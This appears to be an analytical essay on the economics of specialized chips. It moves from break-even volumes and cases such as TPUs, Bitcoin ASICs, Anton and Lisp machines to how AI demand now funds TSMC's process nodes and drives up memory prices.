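The price of the competing chips matters even more. If the company had to pay $30,000 for each one instead of $10,000, it would break even on its own design at about 21,000 chips.

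### When the design costs $37

In software, AI has already made specialized designs very cheap. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) studies SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to set the variables in a logical formula to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Engineers use them to check circuits and software, among other things, and normally rely on one general-purpose solver for every kind of formula.

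The researchers instead had an AI coding agent write a new solver from scratch for each of 189 families of formulas. The agent practised on 80% of the formulas in a family, and the researchers tested its solver on the rest. They compared it with whichever of four competition-winning solvers had done best on the practice formulas. A full run took an hour and a half on average and cost $37. The specialized solvers won in 64% of families. On a score that combines speed with a penalty for each unsolved formula, they did about 12 times better on average, or 5 times better after including the time to check the answers. A general-purpose solver built from more than a hundred of the prototypes won the SAT track at the field's 2026 competition.

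At that price, the break-even volume is small. In simulations that counted the time spent writing the solver, specialization was the best strategy for most families once there were more than 2,000 formulas to solve.

Green and colleagues set three conditions for this approach: the task must have varied workloads, a measurable goal and answers that are easy to check. They contrast the low cost of software with the extreme expense of taping out a chip, and they did not design any hardware. Chip design often meets the first two conditions, but its results are harder to check. A SAT solver can be unreliable and still useful, because a separate program checks each answer and rejects the wrong ones. A chip has to work for years on inputs that nobody tested, and correcting its circuits means making new chips. Checking can be a bottleneck even in software. On one family of problems, the specialized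 solver scored 917 times better than the general one before the researchers counted checking time, and more than three times worse afterward.

Cheap specialized software could expand the market for specialized chips by reducing the cost of rewriting programs for them. But it also makes programs run faster on ordinary CPUs, which shrinks the chips' advantage. If new software makes a task run five times as fast on a CPU, a chip that was ten times as fast as the CPU is now only twice as fast.

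## Markets that carried a specialized chip, and markets that did not

The break-even calculation implies that a specialized chip should survive if its buyers would otherwise spend clearly more on slower hardware than the chip cost to design. The history of computing provides a rough test, because some specialized chips had such buyers, some never did, and a few lost them.

### Games, neural networks and the hardware lottery

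Graphics chips became a large business in the 1990s, when CPU speeds were growing more than 50% a year and most specialized chips failed. Graphics chips drew images far faster than CPUs could, and players bought tens of millions of graphics cards a year. In its fiscal year 2005, Nvidia had about $2 billion in sales, nearly all from graphics, and spent roughly a sixth of that on research and development. It could afford new designs every year or two, so its chips improved alongside the CPU. The break-even formula compares improving CPUs with one fixed chip, but a maker with sales far above the threshold can keep replacing its chip.

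AI researchers later used GPUs without having paid for their development. Hooker (2020) uses the term "hardware lottery" in *The Hardware Lottery* for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks are her main example. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognized cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. *TPU transformation* (Gartenberg, 2024) quotes the co-founder of a 2012 start-up whose partner bought used gaming GPUs online and built servers from them on a coffee table. As late as fiscal 2016, games brought in more than half of Nvidia's revenue and data centres about 7%.

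*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young et al., 2017) describes SPERT-II, a workstation with a custom neural-network chip that researchers used for speech recognition from 1995. It trained networks 20 times as fast as a SPARC-20 workstation and ran them 25 times as fast, but its builders deployed only 25 machines. With CPUs improving 52% a year, a 20-fold lead lasts a little over seven years. At 22% a year, the typical rate after 2005, it lasts 15 years.

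Hooker argues that such chips failed because they had no consumer market to pay for repeated redesigns. That fits the numbers, but neural networks in the 1990s also lacked the large data sets that later made them useful, so better hardware alone might not have been enough. Her argument does show a weakness in any market-size threshold, because demand depends partly on which chips already exist. Few people wanted hardware for neural networks until researchers had used cheap GPUs to show what the networks could do.

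Success in one large market doesn't guarantee that a chip will succeed in others. IBM, Sony and Toshiba developed the Cell processor used in the PlayStation 3, which sold more than 80 million units. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* reports that the Cell line ended after three years, partly because programmers found the chip so difficult to use. Nvidia avoided this problem by creating CUDA, a programming language that made its GPUs easier to use for other work.

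### Google's voice-search forecast

Google first discussed special hardware for its data centres in 2006 and decided against it. Jouppi and colleagues explain that only a few applications could have used it, and that those could run almost free on computers that would otherwise have stood idle, so a new chip would have saved little money.

In 2013 Google estimated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the neural networks that recognize speech would require it to double its data centres. It set out to make a chip for inference that was ten times as cost-effective as a GPU, and bought ordinary GPUs for training. Outside experts estimated that the 15-month project cost tens of millions of dollars.

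Google expected to make fewer than 10,000 of the first TPU, according to an engineer whom Gartenberg quotes, and ended up making more than 100,000. The smaller number is well below Thompson and Spanuth's threshold of 27,000 chips for a tenfold speed-up, but that threshold assumes $100 CPUs, and Google was buying server chips, which cost more.

The test gives a more sensible answer in dollars. Jouppi and colleagues found the TPU 29 times as fast as a server CPU on Google's own mix of networks. But their CPU programs mostly used numbers longer than 8 bits, and the one network they rewrote for 8-bit arithmetic ran about 3.5 times as fast as before. If the others had gained as much, the TPU would be only about eight times as fast as the CPU. At that ratio, 10,000 TPUs would do the work of some 83,000 CPUs. At an assumed $2,000 each, the CPUs would cost $166 million, several times the likely cost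 of designing the TPU.

Rewriting software for the TPU cost Google little. The six neural networks that made up 95% of the chip's work took between 100 and 1,500 lines of code each, and the rest of each application stayed on the CPU. At Thompson and Spanuth's figure of $11 a line, the longest would cost $16,500 to rewrite.

### Custom chips by the million

Cloud companies now buy so many of their own AI chips that the design cost hardly matters. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chip sales, estimates that Google paid Broadcom $7 billion to $7.5 billion for TPUs in 2024 and about $12 billion in 2025. It estimates that a sixth-generation TPU costs about $4,100 and a seventh-generation one $12,000, which implies that Google bought between one and three million chips in 2025. Amazon said in February 2026 that it had more than 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips in place. At an estimated $4,000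 each, they cost about $5.6 billion. Epoch AI cautions in *AI Chip Sales* that most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

TPU volumes have grown since. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter. Broadcom's quarterly AI revenue, which includes networking chips, more than tripled in a year to $16.7 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Broadcom Q3 2026* (2026).

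These chips have a much smaller advantage than the first TPU had, because they compete with GPUs that Nvidia now designs for AI. The research firm SemiAnalysis finds that the seventh-generation TPU delivers up to 50% more performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300. If the same ratio applied to the price of the chips alone, a $12,000 TPU would replace $18,000 worth of GPUs. The $6,000 saving would repay a $500 million design after 83,000 chips, or about ten days of shipments at the late-2026 rate. A 10% advantage would repay it after 417,000 chips, or seven weeks of shipments.

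A market that large can pay for more designs, and for more specialized ones. Peddie (2026), in *Google accelerates TPU cadence for AI*, reports that Google has gone from one new TPU every two years to two in a single year. Google says in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that it now makes one chip for training models and another for serving them. But it still avoids extreme specialization. Norm Jouppi told Gartenberg that from the second TPU onwards, his team gave up the last 10–20% of optimization so that a change in AI models wouldn't make the chip obsolete within a year.

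Google is also finding outside customers. According to SemiAnalysis, the AI developer Anthropic has committed to more than a million TPUs, buying about 400,000 outright and renting the rest. Meta, which spent just under $1 billion with Broadcom in 2024, has had much less volume over which to spread its costs.

### Bitcoin miners paid in advance

Bitcoin's first specialized chips needed a far smaller market. Miners earn new bitcoins by guessing the answer to a puzzle. Miners first used CPUs, moved to GPUs in October 2010 when free software appeared, and tried FPGAs from June 2011. Xie and colleagues report that FPGAs used as little as a fifth of the energy of mass-produced GPUs but struggled to match them on purchase price.

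Three small companies then raced to make ASICs with money from the miners. Butterfly Labs took more than $250,000 in orders on the first day of sales in June 2012, while its masks cost about $500,000. It promised machines that would earn 20 to 50 times as many bitcoins per dollar as GPUs. ASICMINER raised about $160,000 by selling shares on internet forums. Avalon sold 300 machines in advance for $1,299 each, or $390,000 in total. Each machine held 300 chips, so 90,000 simple chips on an old process node were enough to support a design.

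GPU performance per dollar was doubling every two to three years, far too slowly to close a gap of 20 times or more before the ASICs had paid for themselves. The first Avalon customer received a machine in January 2013 that earned about 15 bitcoins on its first day. It had a price equal to 108 bitcoins, so at that pace it would have repaid the buyer in about a week. The main risk to buyers was other ASICs, because every new machine reduced everyone else's share of the coins. Butterfly Labs' chips used four to eight times as much power as planned, and the company took until almost November 2013 to clear its backlog, so its customers missed the most profitable months.

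### What happened when the Bitcoin price fell

The price of bitcoin has collapsed twice since the mining industry matured, each time shrinking the market for specialized mining chips. It fell from nearly $20,000 in December 2017 to about $3,200 a year later, and from almost $69,000 in November 2021 to about $16,000 in November 2022. Bitmain, the largest maker of mining machines, cut staff after the first crash and let its plans for a stock-market listing lapse. After the second, revenue at its rival Canaan fell by about two-thirds in 2023.

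Companies kept releasing new chips, and the table shows how much energy leading machines used per trillion hashes. The first row is calculated from the power and speed that Xie and colleagues give for the Avalon machine, and the others are Bitmain's specifications for its air-cooled models.

| Machine | First shipped | Joules per trillion hashes | Yearly fall since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
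| Avalon | January 2013 | 9,100 | – |
| Antminer S9 | mid-2016 | 98 | 74% |
| Antminer S15 | December 2018 | 57 | 19% |
| Antminer S19 Pro | May 2020 | 29.5 | 37% |
| Antminer S19 XP | July 2022 | 21.5 | 14% |
| Antminer S21 | early 2024 | 17.5 | 12% |
| Antminer S21 XP | late 2024 | 13.5 | about 30% |

Efficiency gains slowed most between 2016 and 2018, mostly during a boom. By 2016 Bitcoin chips had nearly caught up with the newest process nodes, and moving to newer nodes had produced most of their earlier gains. The chips' energy use fell faster in the year and a half after the 2018 low than in the two and a half years before it. After the 2022 crash it fell a little more slowly for a while, then faster once the price had recovered. There are few models, and their launch dates depend on when a foundry has a new node ready, so neither crash has a clear effect on the trend.

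Both tests are weaker than they appear because a chip takes a year or more to develop. Bitmain had therefore paid for most of the work on the S15 before prices reached their low. The S19 Pro is better evidence because it arrived 17 months after that low.

The bitcoin mining market never shrank to anywhere near the point where it could not support a new chip design. In late 2016, when the S9 was the newest machine, miners received about 1,800 new bitcoins a day, worth around $0.5 billion a year. At the 2018 low, the same number of coins was worth $2.1 billion a year, and at the 2022 low, 900 new coins a day were worth $5.3 billion a year. Price falls of around 80% hurt the companies badly, but miners still received far more than a new design cost.

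Chips designed only to mine Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, lost nearly their whole market in September 2022, when Ethereum stopped using mining. They could then mine only a few minor coins. Nvidia lost the same customers for its graphics cards. Its gaming revenue, which had included many sales to miners, fell from $3.6 billion in the spring quarter of 2022 to $1.6 billion in the autumn, though demand from gamers had weakened too. But Nvidia's chips had other buyers, and it launched a new generation of graphics cards in October 2022 and another in early 2025.

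### Too few buyers, or too little speed-up

Climate scientists could use a faster chip but can't easily pay for one. Thompson and Spanuth cite a 2008 proposal from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory for a machine that would model the climate in fine detail, using about 20 million small, efficient processor cores. Nobody built it, although its designers estimated that it would cost $75 million and draw 4 megawatts, compared with about $1 billion and some 200 megawatts for an equivalent machine with ordinary server chips.

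No climate centre was about to buy a $1 billion machine, so the comparison with one is misleading. A large climate model can also have more than a million lines of code, which would cost over $11 million to rewrite at Thompson and Spanuth's rate, and scientists revise it constantly. Most have stayed with off-the-shelf hardware, including GPUs whose development other buyers have paid for.

Transaction databases have the opposite problem, with many users but little to gain from a specialized chip. If a chip cut the cost of running these databases by 5%, its buyers would have to be spending $600 million a year on them for the savings to cover a $30 million design within a year. Banks together may well spend that much, but they use different software and would have to agree on one chip.

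Some other database work gains much more. Searching billions of old records for patterns is regular, parallel work, and Netezza sold machines that used FPGAs to do it. IBM bought Netezza for about $1.7 billion in 2010.

### Anton and the single rich buyer

Molecular simulation, like climate modelling, has few buyers, but one was willing to pay for specialized machines. David Shaw, who made a fortune with the hedge fund D. E. Shaw, set up a research company that designs Anton, a series of supercomputers that simulate how proteins and other molecules move, atom by atom. Xie and colleagues list the first two Antons among their examples of specialized machines, along with GRAPE-8, a chip for physical simulations.

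A simulation of this kind advances in steps of about two quadrillionths of a second, and each step depends on the one before. Adding more ordinary computers helps only up to a point, because they spend a growing share of their time exchanging data. The first Anton, which started work in 2008 with 512 custom chips, could simulate about 16 microseconds of a small protein's motion per day. The best general-purpose machines could simulate less than half a microsecond per day. A simulation of one millisecond therefore took Anton about two months and would have taken a general-purpose machine more than five years.

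If the design cost $30 million and Shaw's company built ten such machines, each of the 5,120 chips would carry nearly $6,000 of design cost. No mass-market buyer would accept that for a chip of this kind, but a buyer who wants a result that no other machine can produce in time might easily accept it. The break-even formulas leave out that kind of value because they count only cost savings on existing work.

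Anton is consistent with the idea of a threshold, but it shows that the threshold should be measured in funding rather than number of customers, since one person can fund a chip as well as a million customers can. However, a chip with a single patron depends on that patron's interest and wealth, and no company can plan on finding one.

Anton's small market has meant long gaps between generations. The second machine followed in 2014 and the third in 2021, while Nvidia and Google now release AI chips every year or so. Each Anton was still much faster than the last. On the same small protein, the second machine was about five times as fast as the first, a gain of roughly 30% a year. The third was about ten times as fast as the second on many larger simulations and, according to its designers, over 100 times as fast as any other supercomputer. Part of the speedup came from better manufacturing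 that other customers had paid for, as the chips moved from 90 nanometres to 40 and then to 7.

### Lisp machines and supercomputers

A Lisp machine was a workstation built to run programs in Lisp, the main language of AI research in the 1970s and 1980s. Lisp programs constantly check the type of their data, and these machines did the checking in hardware while they did the arithmetic. Symbolics, the best-known maker, launched its main model in 1983. Manufacturers had built perhaps 7,000 Lisp machines by 1988, which typically sold for $50,000 to $100,000 each, so total sales were probably between $350 million and $700 million.

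That was enough to pay for several designs, but the machines' lead was too small to last. Ordinary processors improving at 52% a year close a threefold gap in 2.6 years. By 1987 companies such as Sun sold workstations that ran Lisp well enough for a fraction of the price, and the market for Lisp machines collapsed. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt that year and Symbolics in 1993.

The order of events suggests that rival chips started the collapse of the Lisp machine market. Companies that sold expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists, had begun moving their products to ordinary computers while those products were still selling. People often blame the collapse on the "AI winter", when businesses and governments lost interest in AI, but spending on AI weakened more generally towards the end of the decade. That decline removed any chance that a later Lisp machine could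 regain the lead.

Companies continued designing Lisp processors briefly after the market began to decline. Texas Instruments put one on a single chip in 1987, and Symbolics did the same about a year later. No comparable line of chips followed. In the 1990s, Symbolics sold software that emulated its Lisp machine on an ordinary Alpha processor.

Specialized supercomputers also failed commercially. Thinking Machines made the Connection Machine, which had up to 65,536 very simple processors. Hooker attributes the company's 1994 bankruptcy to the end of funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. But in its 1991 model, the company had already replaced most of its own processor design with SPARC processors, the kind in Sun's workstations. Japan's government spent roughly $400 million on its Fifth Generation project between 1982 and 1992, partly on parallel machines for logic programs.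 The project produced working computers but no lasting market for them.

Cray's machines used vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers. About two-thirds of the world's 500 fastest computers were vector machines in 1993, but fewer than one in twenty were by late 2005. The share fell partly because military orders declined after the Cold War. But laboratories kept buying supercomputers, now built from thousands of mass-produced processors, and Cray Research itself began selling such a machine in 1993.

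Supercomputers shifted back toward specialized processors once CPU improvement slowed. Thompson and Spanuth report that in 2018, specialized processors for the first time added more computing power to the list of the 500 fastest supercomputers than general-purpose processors did. Most of those specialized processors were GPUs, which also had a mass market outside supercomputing.

### Losing a market when CPUs improve slowly

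The table compares the cases. The rates for CPUs are approximate, and refer to speed before 2005 and to performance per dollar after 2009.

| Case | Size of market | Lead over rival | Rival's yearly improvement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics chips, 1990s to 2005 | tens of millions of cards a year | large, for graphics | CPUs, over 50% | frequent new designs |
| SPERT-II, 1995 | 25 workstations | 20–25 × | CPUs, over 50% | no mass market |
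| Lisp machines, 1980s | about 7,000 in all | gone by about 1987 | CPUs, about 50% | overtaken, then demand fell |
| Specialized supercomputers, 1990s | hundreds of machines | gone during the decade | CPUs, over 50% | mostly overtaken |
| First TPU, 2015 | over 100,000 chips | 8–29 × | CPUs, 10–15% | many successors |
| First Bitcoin ASICs, 2013 | 90,000 chips for one maker | 20–50 × per dollar | GPUs, 25–40% | many successors |
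| Custom AI chips, 2025–26 | millions a year | up to 1.5 × per dollar | AI GPUs, fast | faster releases |
| Anton, from 2008 | one main buyer | over 30 × | CPUs, 10–15% | new design every 6–7 years |
| Climate machine, 2008 proposal | a few laboratories | 13 × per dollar (estimate) | CPUs, 10–15% | never built |
| Transaction databases | very large | little | CPUs, 10–15% | no widely used chip |

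In the 1980s and 1990s, a specialized chip that lost its customers also lost its performance lead within a few years. Buyers who left usually had a better general-purpose chip to switch to, so it is hard to tell whether the lost customers or the lost lead caused a chip to fail. A tenfold lead over CPUs lasts five and a half years if CPUs improve 52% a year, but 20 years if they improve 12%. A maker that loses its market today could therefore stop designing new chips and still have the best chip for the task for a long time.

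When CPUs improve slowly, a specialized chip can keep its lead over them for longer, but someone still has to pay for the next design. Since 2005, specialized chips have kept improving through deep falls in demand when the remaining buyers could still cover the cost of a new design, as after the Bitcoin crashes, or when another group of customers wanted the same chip, as with Nvidia's graphics cards. Judging by Anton, a very small market can still support new designs at longer intervals if someone is willing to pay for them and larger markets keep funding new process nodes. The chips that could mine only Ethereum had neither a patron nor a sizable second market, and slow CPU progress did not help them.

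## Who pays for progress in general-purpose and AI chips

David Shaw could pay for the design of Anton, but its chips used process nodes that sales of phones, PCs and servers had already funded. Phone makers were the largest source of that money in 2019, but buyers of data-centre chips have since overtaken them. Those buyers also pay for several parts of an AI chip that hardly anyone else wants.

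### How sales pay for improvement

*General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) studies the few technologies that spread through a whole economy, such as the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor. A general-purpose technology has many uses, keeps improving for decades and makes its users' inventions more worthwhile. For example, a faster processor makes it worth writing a better spreadsheet program, and the program gives more people a reason to buy the next processor.

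They argued that this cycle runs too slowly when chipmakers and users deal with each other only as buyers and sellers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a better processor costs $10 billion to develop and would bring its maker $8 billion in profit before that cost and its users $6 billion in benefits. Together they would gain $4 billion, but the maker would lose $2 billion, so it doesn't develop the chip. Users invest too little in software for the same reason, and neither side can easily predict what the other will invent. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call the result "too little, too late" innovation. A company like Google, which designs chips for its own services, avoids part of this problem because it receives both the maker's and the user's gains.

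*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* applies the idea to CPUs. In 1969 the Japanese company Busicom asked Intel for a chip that would run a calculator. Intel instead built a processor that could run software for any task, and finished it in 1971. Each improvement in such processors attracted new buyers, whose purchases paid for the next improvement. In the ten years to 2017, Intel spent $183 billion on research and factories.

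Thompson and Spanuth contrast processors with electric motors. In the 1910s, Hamilton Beach sold a "home motor" for $11.50 that could drive several household machines, while a sewing machine with its own motor cost $35. The universal motor didn't improve as fast as processors later did. If it had, homes might still use one, but every appliance now has a motor designed for it.

### The cycle in reverse

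Thompson and Spanuth argue that CPUs are now losing users to specialized products, as the home motor did. As CPUs improve more slowly, people replace them less often, and some move to specialized chips. CPU makers then have less money for the next improvement, so progress slows again and more users leave. They call this the fragmentation cycle.

They expected it to split computing into a fast lane and a slow lane. Deep learning and other tasks with suitable calculations and enough buyers would get their own rapidly improving chips. Everything else would stay on CPUs that improved less and less. Some users in the fast lane would also be worse off than before, because they would have preferred to stay on CPUs if CPUs had kept improving.

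In the long term, according to the working paper, the expense of rewriting software would also keep users of specialized hardware from switching to a successor to silicon chips, which would give companies less reason to develop one.

Thompson and Spanuth estimated that the cost of staying at the leading edge of chip manufacturing rose 13% a year while the chip market grew 5% a year. The remaining manufacturers had made up the difference by taking over the customers of those that dropped out. The number of companies with a leading-edge factory fell from 25 in 2002–03 to four by 2016, so the average remaining company's share of the market grew about 14% a year. GlobalFoundries dropped out in 2018, leaving TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

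Thompson and Spanuth calculated that on these trends the leading edge would support only one manufacturer by 2026 if the market stopped growing, or by 2032 if it grew 5% a year. By then, the cost of one new factory per node would equal all leading-edge revenue. They did not expect consolidation to go that far, but used the calculation to argue that manufacturers would have to release new nodes much more slowly.

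The working paper's figures don't produce those dates. It estimates that a new factory costs $7 billion and that developing a node costs about the same. Spread over two years, the total is about $7 billion a year. Leading-edge chips brought in at most about $103 billion a year. If costs grew 13% a year, they would equal revenue in about 2039 in a flat market, and in the 2050s in a market growing 5% a year. Both published dates fit a starting cost of about $34 billion a year, nearly five times the working paper's figure.

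### The forecasts and the record

Many of the experts whom Thompson and Spanuth interviewed doubted that going past 7 nanometres would be profitable. They also cited a more optimistic forecast from the research firm Gartner that manufacturers would produce 5-nanometre chips at scale by 2026, but TSMC did so in 2020.

The table gives the dates when TSMC began volume production. The revenue shares come from *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the company's results.

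| Node | Volume production | Time since previous node | Share of wafer revenue, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm | spring 2018 | – | 10% |
| 5 nm | spring 2020 | 2 years | 28% |
| 3 nm | end of 2022 | 2½ years | 33% |
| 2 nm | end of 2025 | 3 years | 8% |
| A14 | planned for 2028 | about 3 years | – |

The three nodes that the interviewees doubted now bring in 69% of TSMC's wafer revenue. Even if wafers make up only 85% of the company's total revenue, these nodes brought in more than $27 billion in one quarter. TSMC's total revenue was $8.49 billion in the third quarter of 2018, just before the working paper appeared (TSMC 2018).

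Three manufacturers also remain at the leading edge, since Samsung and Intel both began making chips in what they call the 2-nanometre class in 2025. TSMC is far ahead of them in sales to outside customers, with around 70% of the contract-manufacturing market, so the forecast was more accurate about concentration than about the number of companies. Newcomers are unlikely to succeed. 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, reports that TSMC was discussing whether to use capacity at Elon Musk's planned Terafab, but only if TSMC ran the factory.

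The prediction of slower progress has been more accurate. The gap between nodes has grown from two years to about three, and each node brings smaller improvements. According to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its A14 node will fit close to 20% more transistors into the same area than the 2-nanometre node, and will either run 10–15% faster at the same power or use 25–30% less power at the same speed. Under Dennard scaling, each node doubled the number of transistors in the same area and raised the clock rate by 40% without increasing power per unit area.

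Costs have also risen as predicted. In the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's finance chief said that 2-nanometre capacity costs substantially more to build than the same amount of 3-nanometre capacity, and that A14 capacity will cost even more.

The forecast failed mainly because it assumed slow sales growth. TSMC's quarterly revenue rose from $8.49 billion to $46.7 billion in eight years, or 24% a year. The company spent about $10.5 billion on factories and equipment in 2018 and planned to spend $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026. But the planned 2026 spending is only about 35% of expected revenue, compared with 31% in 2018. Most of the increase pays for more factories, not the fixed cost of reaching a new node.

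AI spending explains only the later part of this growth. TSMC (2023) reported revenue of $17.28 billion for the third quarter of 2023, which implies growth of 15% a year over the previous five years. Since then, revenue has grown by an average of 39% a year. TSMC had begun making 3-nanometre chips within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, so customers outside AI must have justified most of the investment in the 5- and 3-nanometre nodes.

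### From phones to data centres

TSMC reports its revenue by the kind of product its chips go into. In the third quarter of 2019, phones brought in 49% and high-performance computing 29%. By late 2026, high-performance computing brought in more than phones. The dollar figures below are calculated from the company's percentages.

| Period | Total revenue | Phones | High-performance computing |
|---|---|---|---|
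| Third quarter of 2019 | $9.4 billion | 49% ($4.6 billion) | 29% ($2.7 billion) |
| Average quarter of 2025 | $30.5 billion | 29% ($8.8 billion) | 58% ($17.7 billion) |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $40.2 billion | 22% ($8.8 billion) | 66% ($26.5 billion) |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $46.7 billion | 21% ($9.8 billion) | 68% ($31.8 billion) |

High-performance computing accounts for 78% of the growth over these seven years, but phone revenue has also doubled and now exceeds the entire company's 2019 revenue.

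"High-performance computing" is also a much wider category than AI. TSMC (2020) listed PCs, tablets, servers, base stations and game consoles under it. TSMC said AI accelerators brought in a "high-teens" percentage of its 2025 revenue, or roughly $22 billion. Phones brought in about $35 billion that year, and the rest of high-performance computing nearly $50 billion. Some of that remaining revenue also depends on AI, since AI data centres need CPUs and network chips, which TSMC doesn't count as accelerators.

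AI's share of TSMC's revenue is growing fast. In January 2026 the company expected revenue from AI accelerators to grow by a mid-to-high-fifties percentage a year between 2024 and 2029, and total revenue by about 25% a year. If accelerators made up 15% of revenue in 2024, these rates would raise their share to about 45% in 2029.

Phones matter more to chip progress than their share of revenue suggests, because they usually use a new node first. Apple's phone chips were among the first products at 7, 5 and 3 nanometres, and TSMC's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited Q4 FY2020 Earnings Call* (2021) attributes the early demand for 5 nanometres to 5G phones and high-performance computing. A phone chip covers about 100 square millimetres and a large AI die about 800. Defects are most common when a node is new, and they ruin a much larger share of big dies than of small ones. Phone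 makers therefore pay for much of the early production from which TSMC learns to reduce defects, and AI chips move to the node once it has fewer of them.

### What AI chips share with other chips

AI companies share the cost of some inputs to AI chips with other buyers, but they pay nearly all the cost of other inputs.

| Input | Who pays besides AI companies |
|---|---|
| Process nodes | makers of phones, PCs, servers and consoles |
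| Design software | every chip designer |
| Stacked memory | a few buyers of supercomputers and network equipment |
| Advanced packaging | makers of some server CPUs and high-end PCs |
| Low-precision arithmetic | phone and PC makers, for small AI circuits |
| Fast links between chips | supercomputer centres and, for some parts, network operators |

Stacked memory, or high-bandwidth memory, consists of several memory dies on top of each other, with thousands of vertical wires running through them. Each stack has 1,024 or 2,048 data connections to the processor beside it, while a standard PC memory module has 64. AMD put stacked memory in gaming cards in 2015, but consumer cards soon went back to cheaper memory, and AI is now the main market for stacked memory. Its memory cells are much the same as those in a PC, so buyers of other kinds of memory still help pay for making them smaller.

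Advanced packaging joins the processor to its memory, and increasingly to a second processor, through a thin layer of very fine wiring. Phones do not need packages as large as the largest ones TSMC now makes. According to 张, those have five times the area that TSMC's equipment can print in one exposure, and the company is developing versions with nine and fourteen times that area.

Dally's breakdown of the gain in peak speed from Nvidia's 2012 K20X to the B200 roughly shows how much each group of inputs has contributed. His factors multiply to a 4,800-fold gain, or 12.2 doublings. Newer nodes accounted for 1.6 of these doublings, or 13%. Shorter numbers, matrix instructions and skipped zeros accounted for 9.6, and joining two dies in one package accounted for one. If nodes also get credit for all the extra transistors they fit into the same area, their share rises to at most 26%.

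The split is more extreme for the step from the H100 to the B200. Shorter number formats and a second die supplied two of the 2.3 doublings, and everything else, including a slightly better version of the same node, supplied the remaining 14%. Memory speed, which often matters more than peak speed when a model generates text, has also depended mostly on stacked memory.

These shares show that AI chips have improved mainly through changes that other buyers have little reason to fund. They don't measure how much the chips would have improved without one of the inputs, since most of the added arithmetic units needed the space that newer nodes freed up.

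The shared inputs cost far more than shorter number formats, which needed clever engineering but no new factories. TSMC planned to spend 70–80% of its 2026 investment budget, or $42 billion to $51 billion, on advanced nodes. It planned to spend another 10–20%, or $6 billion to $13 billion, on packaging, testing, mask-making and some smaller items combined.

If a 4-nanometre wafer costs $18,000 and yields 30 good dies of the B200's size, the two dies in a B200 cost $1,200. At an assumed $15 per gigabyte, its 192 gigabytes of stacked memory cost about $2,900. On these assumptions, AI buyers pay memory makers more per chip than they pay for leading-edge silicon.

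### CPUs on nodes that AI helps to fund

The fragmentation cycle depends on buyers who leave CPUs no longer paying to improve them. This was largely true when Intel dominated, because it designed its own CPUs and built factories mainly to make them. But a foundry such as TSMC makes both CPUs and AI chips, so a company that replaces TSMC-made CPUs with TSMC-made AI chips still helps pay for the next node, which CPU designers can use too. The company stops paying only for the design of the next CPU, which costs much less than a node.

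Thompson and Spanuth also expected specialized chips to weaken demand for new factories, because companies would use each chip for longer and make it on older nodes. Instead, AI companies have introduced new designs about every year, made at or near the leading edge. TSMC spent $167 billion on factories and equipment and $30 billion on research in the five years to 2025. The total, $197 billion, is more than the $183 billion Intel spent in ten years.

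CPU makers have used the resulting nodes. AMD's largest server CPU had 64 cores in 2019, at 7 nanometres, and 192 in late 2024, at 3 nanometres. By AMD's figures for the generations in between, each core also does about 1.6 times as much work per clock cycle. The list price rose from $6,950 to $14,813, so performance per dollar grew about 2.2-fold in five years, or 17% a year. This estimate is generous because the newer cores have less memory close by and the chip draws more than twice the power. Even so, CPUs are still improving, though more slowly than AI chips, and there is no sign here of the second slowdown that Thompson and Spanuth expected between 2020 and 2025.

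AI has also created new demand for CPUs. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in July 2026 that AI agents were reviving the role of CPUs in AI data centres. Between reasoning steps, an agent searches files, runs programs and calls other software, and these tasks run on CPUs. Wei added that almost all designers of such CPUs are TSMC customers, whichever instruction set they use.

Intel fits the fragmentation story much better. Its fixed costs grew from 60% of its variable costs to over 100% in the decade before the working paper. In July 2025 it warned investors that it might stop developing its next node, 14A, if it could not find a large outside customer. The US government took a stake of about 10% the following month, and in September Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion, so some of the profit from AI chips went directly to the best-known maker of CPUs. Samsung can also draw on AI money.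 An analyst pointed out on TSMC's July call that AI demand has made Samsung's memory business highly profitable.

### What AI demand takes from other buyers

A new factory takes years to build, so in the meantime AI companies compete with everyone else for the same supplies. Memory was affected most. Micron, one of the three large memory makers, has said that its stacked memory needs about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory. If manufacturers move 20 of every 100 wafers from ordinary to stacked memory, they make 20% less ordinary memory and gain stacked memory equal to about 7% of the old total.

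Computer makers can't do without memory, so a small shortage can raise prices a great deal. Samsung charged $149 for a 32-gigabyte module in September 2025 and $239 in November. In February 2026 the research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary memory would rise by another 90–95% that quarter. In December 2025 Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand so it could supply larger customers in faster-growing markets.

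AI was not the only cause of high memory prices. Memory makers lost billions of dollars in 2023 after demand for PCs and phones fell. They cut their investment, so they had little spare capacity when demand recovered. High prices should eventually pay for new factories, as they have in earlier memory booms. But in July 2026, TSMC reported that rising component prices were hurting consumer and other price-sensitive markets. TSMC's revenue from phones fell 4% that quarter, while its revenue from high-performance computing rose 20%.

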